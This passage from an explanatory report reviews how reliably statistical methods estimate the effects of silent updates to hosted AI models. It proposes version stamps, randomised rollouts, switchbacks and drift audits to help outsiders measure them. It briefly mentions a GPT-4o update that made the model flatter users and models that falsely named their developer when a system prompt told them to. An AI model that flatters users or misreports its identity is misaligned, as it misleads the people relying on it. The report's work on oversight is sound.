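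While the problem lasted, the team could also have tested this by rerunning ten old tasks, each once on a subscription and once through the API, in random order at about the same time, with the same version of Claude Code and the same settings. If the payment method made no difference, the API run would contain more reasoning in all ten pairs only once in 1,024 such tests. A limit that cut reasoning to a tenth should produce that result. At the report's estimated price of about 35 cents a request, ten tasks of 50 requests each would have cost about $180.

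On November 3, according to Anthropic's changelog (2026), Claude Code's telemetry began to label records with the user's plan and provider. This makes the comparison easier for companies with both kinds of account, though heavy users may prefer subscriptions and give Claude harder work.

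## How reliable are these methods, and which records would improve them?

Nobody observes what the old system would have done after an update, so analysts can't check an estimate of the update's effect against the truth, but they can test the method on cases where they already know the answer. Some economists have applied difference-in-differences to fictitious laws and counted how often it finds an effect. Other researchers have set aside the control group from a randomised experiment and tried to recover the experiment's result without it.

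### Laws that never existed

In *How Much Should We Trust Differences-in-Differences Estimates?* (2004), Bertrand, Duflo and Mullainathan used survey data on American women's wages from 1979 to 1999, averaged by state and year. They picked 25 states and a year at random, pretended that those states had passed a law that year, and estimated its effect on wages. They repeated this at least 200 times. About 5% of the estimates should have been statistically significant at the 5% level, but up to 45% were.

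The cause was autocorrelation. A state's unusually high or low wages tended to last, with a correlation of 0.51 from one year to the next. An imaginary law also stays in force for years, so it can easily coincide with a run of unusually high or low wages. Of 65 published studies that could have had this problem, only five had tried to correct for it.

Estimating the correlation between consecutive years and adjusting for it still left false alarms in 24% of cases. Corrections that use the differences between states worked better when there were enough states.

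| Method | False alarms, 50 states | False alarms, 6 states | Real 2% effect detected, 50 states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary standard errors | 49% | 38% | 66% |
| Block bootstrap, which resamples whole states | 6.5% | 43.5% | 26% |
| Standard errors clustered by state | 6.3% | 11.5% | 27% |
| One average before the law and one after | 5.3% | 6.8% | 16% |

Reducing each state to two averages was the most reliable method, but it missed most real effects. With six states, it detected a 2% effect only 7% of the time, barely above its false alarm rate.

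Studies of hosted models can have the same problem. With ordinary standard errors, the false alarm rate rose from 8% with five years of data to 49% with 21 years, and an analyst with two months of daily refusal rates has 60 periods. How bad the problem is depends on how long unusual spells last. The corrections in the table all need several groups, so an analyst with one updated group and one comparison group can't use any of them.

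Coglianese and Fang (2026), in *An Evaluation of Difference-in-Differences Methods Using Placebo Event Studies*, came closer to that situation by assigning each imaginary event to a single state. They tested 13 methods on more than 134,000 such events, using data on unemployment, employment and house prices. No method was always best. Methods like synthetic control sometimes did much better than the standard two-way fixed-effects model and sometimes much worse.

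The choice of state mattered at least as much as the method. Estimates varied less for large, diverse states such as Texas than for unusual ones such as Alaska, probably because data from other states can match Texas's data more easily. By the same logic, a chatbot update that reached a wide range of users should be easier to study than one that reached a few companies doing specialised work.

Coglianese and Fang advise researchers to run placebo tests on their own data. For a hosted model, the placebo update dates have to fall between real updates, or the estimates will include real effects. When updates arrive every two weeks, few suitable dates remain.

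### Experiments in schools

St. Clair, Cook and Hallberg tested a design called a comparative interrupted time series against a randomised experiment in education. The design projects the earlier trend of a treated group and a comparison group, and then calculates

effect = (treated outcome − its projection) − (comparison outcome − its projection)

*Examining the Internal Validity and Statistical Precision* (2014) compared an experiment's results with estimates that used the same treated schools but replaced the randomly chosen control schools with others, which had been measured six times before the programme began. The estimates were extremely close to the experiment's, whether or not the researchers first matched the schools. Adding earlier measurements helped only when they modelled the difference between the two groups' trends correctly, and could otherwise increase the bias.

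*The Validity and Precision of the Comparative Interrupted Time Series Design* reports three further comparisons in which accuracy also depended on those trends. The design was unbiased where the groups' trends differed in a clear, easily modelled way. *Internal and External Validity of the Comparative Interrupted Time-Series Design* combines 12 such studies and puts the average bias between −0.01 and 0.042 standard deviations.

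A difference of 0.042 standard deviations is small for a school programme, but it could matter for refusals. Each request is either refused or answered, so at a refusal rate of 5.2% the standard deviation is about 22 percentage points. Multiplying that by 0.042 gives 0.9 points, half the 1.8-point effect of the invented assistant's update in earlier sections.

These results also provide little evidence about interrupted time series without a comparison group, often the only design an outsider can use. School programmes usually stay in place for a year or more, while a hosted model may change again within weeks.

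### Facebook's advertising experiments

These methods performed much worse in advertising. Gordon, Zettelmeyer and colleagues analysed 15 Facebook experiments with 500 million user observations in *A Comparison of Approaches to Advertising Measurement* (2018). Facebook had randomly barred some users from seeing a campaign, so the researchers knew its true effect. They then ignored those users and compared people who had seen the adverts with people who could have but had not, adjusting for their characteristics. In half of the studies, every method's estimate of the increase in purchases was wrong by a factor of three.

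Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022), in *Close Enough?*, repeated the exercise with 663 experiments and more than 5,000 facts about each user. They measured lift, the number of extra actions an advert causes as a percentage of those that would have happened anyway. One of their methods matched people who were equally likely to see an advert. The other, double machine learning, predicts who will see the advert and who will act, then measures how the errors in the two predictions are related.

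| Median lift | Experiment | Double machine learning | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle steps, such as filling a basket | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Purchases and other final steps | 5% | 24% | 64% |

Double machine learning estimates differed significantly from the experimental results in 75% of the 1,673 comparisons. Facebook's software shows adverts to people likely to respond, and people who spend more time online both see more adverts and buy more. Gordon and colleagues attribute the differences more to missing data than to the models. The software chooses again each time it can show an advert, and Facebook does not keep all the information behind each choice.

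The warning about selection applies when users choose a new model from a menu or a router assigns them one, but not when an update reaches everyone at once. Difference-in-differences would also have removed fixed differences between people, which these methods could at best predict.

### Software changes with a known answer

*Reevaluating Causal Estimation Methods with Data from a Product Release* (Young and Dillon, 2026) tests observational methods on a Windows feature that Microsoft released in two ways at the same time. In December 2022, Microsoft switched the feature on for a random 2.6% of one group of computers. In a similar group, 4.5% of computers had the feature because their users had chosen it.

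Careful adjustment of the second group's data recovered the experiment's result for a general measure of performance. The researchers first removed computers whose users were almost certain not to choose the feature (32% of the sample) and tuned their prediction models. With badly tuned models, the estimates were no better than a plain comparison of users and non-users.

No method accurately estimated the effect on the outcome that the feature was meant to change. The true effect was a 43% fall, and the best methods estimated a 54% fall. A common sensitivity check did not reveal the error, because it tests only whether a hidden confounder could reduce the effect to zero. A better warning sign was that the recorded characteristics explained almost none of the variation in this outcome.

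*Post Launch Evaluation of Policies in a High-Dimensional Setting* (Nassiri, Bayati and Cooprider, 2025) reports work at Amazon that tested methods related to synthetic control on six past A/B tests. The methods used similar units outside the test to predict what the treated units would have done without the treatment. The estimates matched all six tests in direction and statistical significance, but several were wrong in size. For example, one true effect of 0.17 was estimated as 0.31.

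When the data was three months old, the estimate rose to 0.42, and the method also found a significant effect in the control group, where there was none. The researchers largely fixed this by penalising bias when they tuned the models, which brought the estimate down to 0.16. They seem to have chosen the size of the penalty using the same experiments, so the correction may work less well elsewhere. Projections of refusals several months past an update could have the same bias.

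Nobody appears to have published this kind of check for an update to a hosted AI model. A provider that has run an A/B test of a new model could easily do one by setting the control group aside, estimating the effect from ordinary logs, and comparing that estimate with the A/B test result.

### Records and release practices that replace assumptions

Much of the uncertainty comes from how providers release updates and what they record. Five practices would each remove the need for an assumption that analysts otherwise have to defend.

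| Practice | Assumption it replaces | Main costs |
|---|---|---|
| A version stamp on each answer | Everyone switched on the known date and nothing else changed | Some storage and engineering; may help attackers |
| Random order in a staged rollout | Early and late users would have changed equally | The provider can't choose who goes first |
| A small random group on the old version | The earlier trend would have continued | Running two versions; some users miss fixes |
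| Switching back and forth at random | No other event coincided with the update | Running two versions; inconsistent answers |
| Continued access to old snapshots | A projection matches what the old version would have done | Servers for little-used models; old security flaws |

A provider that adopts none of these practices can still publish more than the averages before and after an update. *Fostering the Ecosystem of AI for Social Impact* (2025) recommends that any before-and-after evaluation report at least the earlier trend and how the population served has changed.

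### A version stamp on each answer

A useful stamp on each answer would identify the weights, system prompt, filter and routing rule that produced it, and preferably the harness. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* describes a case in which the product name was not enough. When Mistral moved its chatbot to a new system in September 2026, its documentation stopped saying which models powered the "Think" option. The answers changed in a single step, and on five of eight measures, every daily value after the switch fell outside the earlier range. The researchers could not tell whether the weights or the software around them had changed.

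The stamp identifying the model has to come from the software that serves the answer, because asking the model is unreliable. Cai and colleagues found that a system prompt could often make open models give a false name and developer. When asked about their size or whether they were quantised, the models gave reliable answers less than 5% of the time.

Adding four eight-byte codes to each answer would take only 32 gigabytes of storage a day for a billion answers. Getting many separate systems to record their versions consistently is harder, and Gordon and colleagues give this as one reason advertising platforms don't log everything an analyst would need. An attacker could also use detailed codes to learn which requests had triggered a filter. A provider could reduce that risk by using meaningless codes and explaining them later. In small experiments, a rare code could identify an account,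 so providers should merge rare codes in any data they make public.

Outsiders would still have to trust that the stamp is accurate. Cai and colleagues discuss trusted execution environments, secure areas of a chip that can certify what is running inside them. These slow a model down less than cryptographic proofs do, but they require particular hardware and the provider's cooperation.

A stamp also doesn't show why a router chose one model over another. The provider would have to record the probability of each choice to show that. Suppose a chatbot receives 10,000 messages, and its router sends most messages from distressed users to model B and most others to model A.

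| Invented | Messages | Chance of going to B | Bad answers from A | Bad answers from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From distressed users | 1,000 | 90% | 20% | 10% |
| Other messages | 9,000 | 10% | 2% | 1% |

Model B is twice as good for both kinds of message. But the logs show 99 bad answers out of 1,800 from B, or 5.5%, and 182 out of 8,200 from A, or 2.2%. If the logs include the probabilities, the analyst can divide each bad answer by the chance that its message went to that model:

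Model A: (20/0.1 + 162/0.9) / 10,000 = 3.8%

Model B: (90/0.9 + 9/0.1) / 10,000 = 1.9%

The calculation estimates the rate each model would have had if it had answered every message. It works only if every message could have gone to either model, but a router with a fixed rule always sends a given message to the same one. Random routing would meet this condition, but deliberately sending some distressed people to the worse model would be hard to justify. A provider could randomize only borderline messages, though the result would then apply only to those.

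### Random order and a group that waits

If a provider draws lots for the order of a staged rollout, parallel trends between early and late users hold on average by design.

Companies have reasons to avoid randomising. *Causal Predictive Optimization and Generation for Business AI* (2025) lists the reasons LinkedIn had when it introduced an AI tool for sales staff: withholding the tool would have lost sales, the company was in a hurry, staff without the tool would have needed different targets, and a small test might have been inconclusive. LinkedIn instead used difference-in-differences, with six months of data from before the launch and six months from after. These objections are weaker for a chatbot with millions of users, because a staged rollout makes some users wait anyway.

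The provider also has to decide whether to randomise conversations or accounts. *How can we assess human-agent interactions?* (2025) describes tests of a software agent in which each new conversation got a random variant and kept it if the user came back. With at least 150 ratings for each variant, a change of model affected ratings more than changes to the harness did. Randomising conversations measures quality quickly, but the same person may use both versions. The provider has to randomise whole accounts to measure retention or how people adapt.

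After the rollout, the provider can keep a small random group on the old version. If the invented assistant's provider had kept 2% of its 10,000 daily requests on the old version for 30 days, the margin of error on the 1.8-point effect would have been about 0.6 points. With 10%, it would have been about 0.3 points. Both margins apply only if requests are independent, and they would be wider if the provider kept whole accounts on the old version.

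Groups held back from an update become less useful with time. Nassiri and colleagues note that they are expensive to maintain, often too small for precise results, and unreliable once other changes reach them. A provider also should not withhold an update that fixes a dangerous fault.

A group chosen at random is still a good comparison if a later change reaches everyone. The design platform in *Enabling Creative Exploration for Vibe Design Agents* changed its models for both groups in its experiment, so comparing the groups within each period gave a fair estimate of the tested feature's effect.

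### Switching back and forth

A provider that can't give two versions to different people at once can alternate them over time, which is called a switchback experiment. One version of Bertrand and colleagues' test with imaginary laws suggests why this helps. They applied the law to the 25 states in ten randomly chosen years instead of every year after a starting date, so a lasting shock affected years with the law and years without it about equally. False alarms fell to 5% with ordinary standard errors, and the method detected a real 2% effect 99% of the time.

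An assistant's provider might run the test for four weeks and give each day of the week the old version twice and the new version twice, in random order. Each day of the week has six possible orders, so there are 6⁷ = 279,936 possible schedules. The analyst calculates the difference in refusals under the real schedule and then under many of the others. If only 1% of them give a difference at least as large, the p-value is 1%. The p-value is valid however strongly one day resembles the next, because the provider chose the schedule at random.

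Switchback designs assume that one day's version doesn't affect the next day's outcome. This can fail, since a user who meets several refusals on Monday may ask for less on Tuesday, and a long conversation may begin on one version and end on the other. Leaving out data from the first hours after each switch helps with conversations that span two versions, but not with changes in users' habits. Switchbacks are therefore better for measuring refusals, errors and response times than for measuring retention.

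### Old snapshots and drift audits

An analyst with access to an old model snapshot can replay prompts through it instead of projecting a trend, as long as the provider has also kept the old filter and routing rules. Replaying real conversations requires storing them, so providers should ask users for consent or use test prompts instead. Providers could save money by loading retired models only when researchers request them, and could limit access to models with known security flaws.

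Researchers who publish results from hosted models can prepare for losing access to the model snapshot they used. *ICML Should Treat Hosted LLM APIs as Versioned Dependencies*, a 2026 position paper addressed to the International Conference on Machine Learning, proposes that papers whose main claims depend on such models include a "drift-audit artifact". It would contain a few probes, a machine-readable record of what the researchers used, and a script to rerun the probes at limited cost. The probes would check properties that should stay the same, such as answer format or whether the model refuses a request.

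A reader whose replication fails could run the script to learn whether the API had changed, though like other probes, it would not show which part had changed. The position paper also asks providers for version numbers that track behaviour and machine-readable changelogs. It predicts that these measures would make replications more stable and shorten the search for a cause when one fails, and researchers could test both predictions.

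### Duties to disclose and reasons not to

Existing rules mostly concern models. Abraham and Bucknall point out that governance frameworks largely omit the system around the model, where many changes happen. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation up to date for regulators and companies that build on the models. California's SB 53, signed in 2025, requires developers of the largest models to publish a report when they deploy a new or substantially modified model. A new routing rule can change the answers people get without producing a new or substantially modified model.

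Providers have some good reasons not to announce every change. They make changes constantly, and a full list would bury the important ones. Details of a filter could help people get around it. Information about a model's outputs can also reveal more than a provider intended. Cai and colleagues describe how several companies restricted an API feature after researchers used it to reconstruct hidden values inside their models.

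Abraham and Bucknall limit their definition of a silent update to changes that materially affect what users experience, which would keep a public list short. But providers often can't tell in advance which changes will do that. OpenAI expected its flattering GPT-4o update to be subtle, and Anthropic's load-balancing change of August 2025 looked routine. It would be safer for providers to log every change automatically with its exact time, announce those that seem important, and disclose the rest after a delay. Anthropic published its account of its 2025 bugs within two weeks of starting the last fixes, which suggests that a short delay can be enough.
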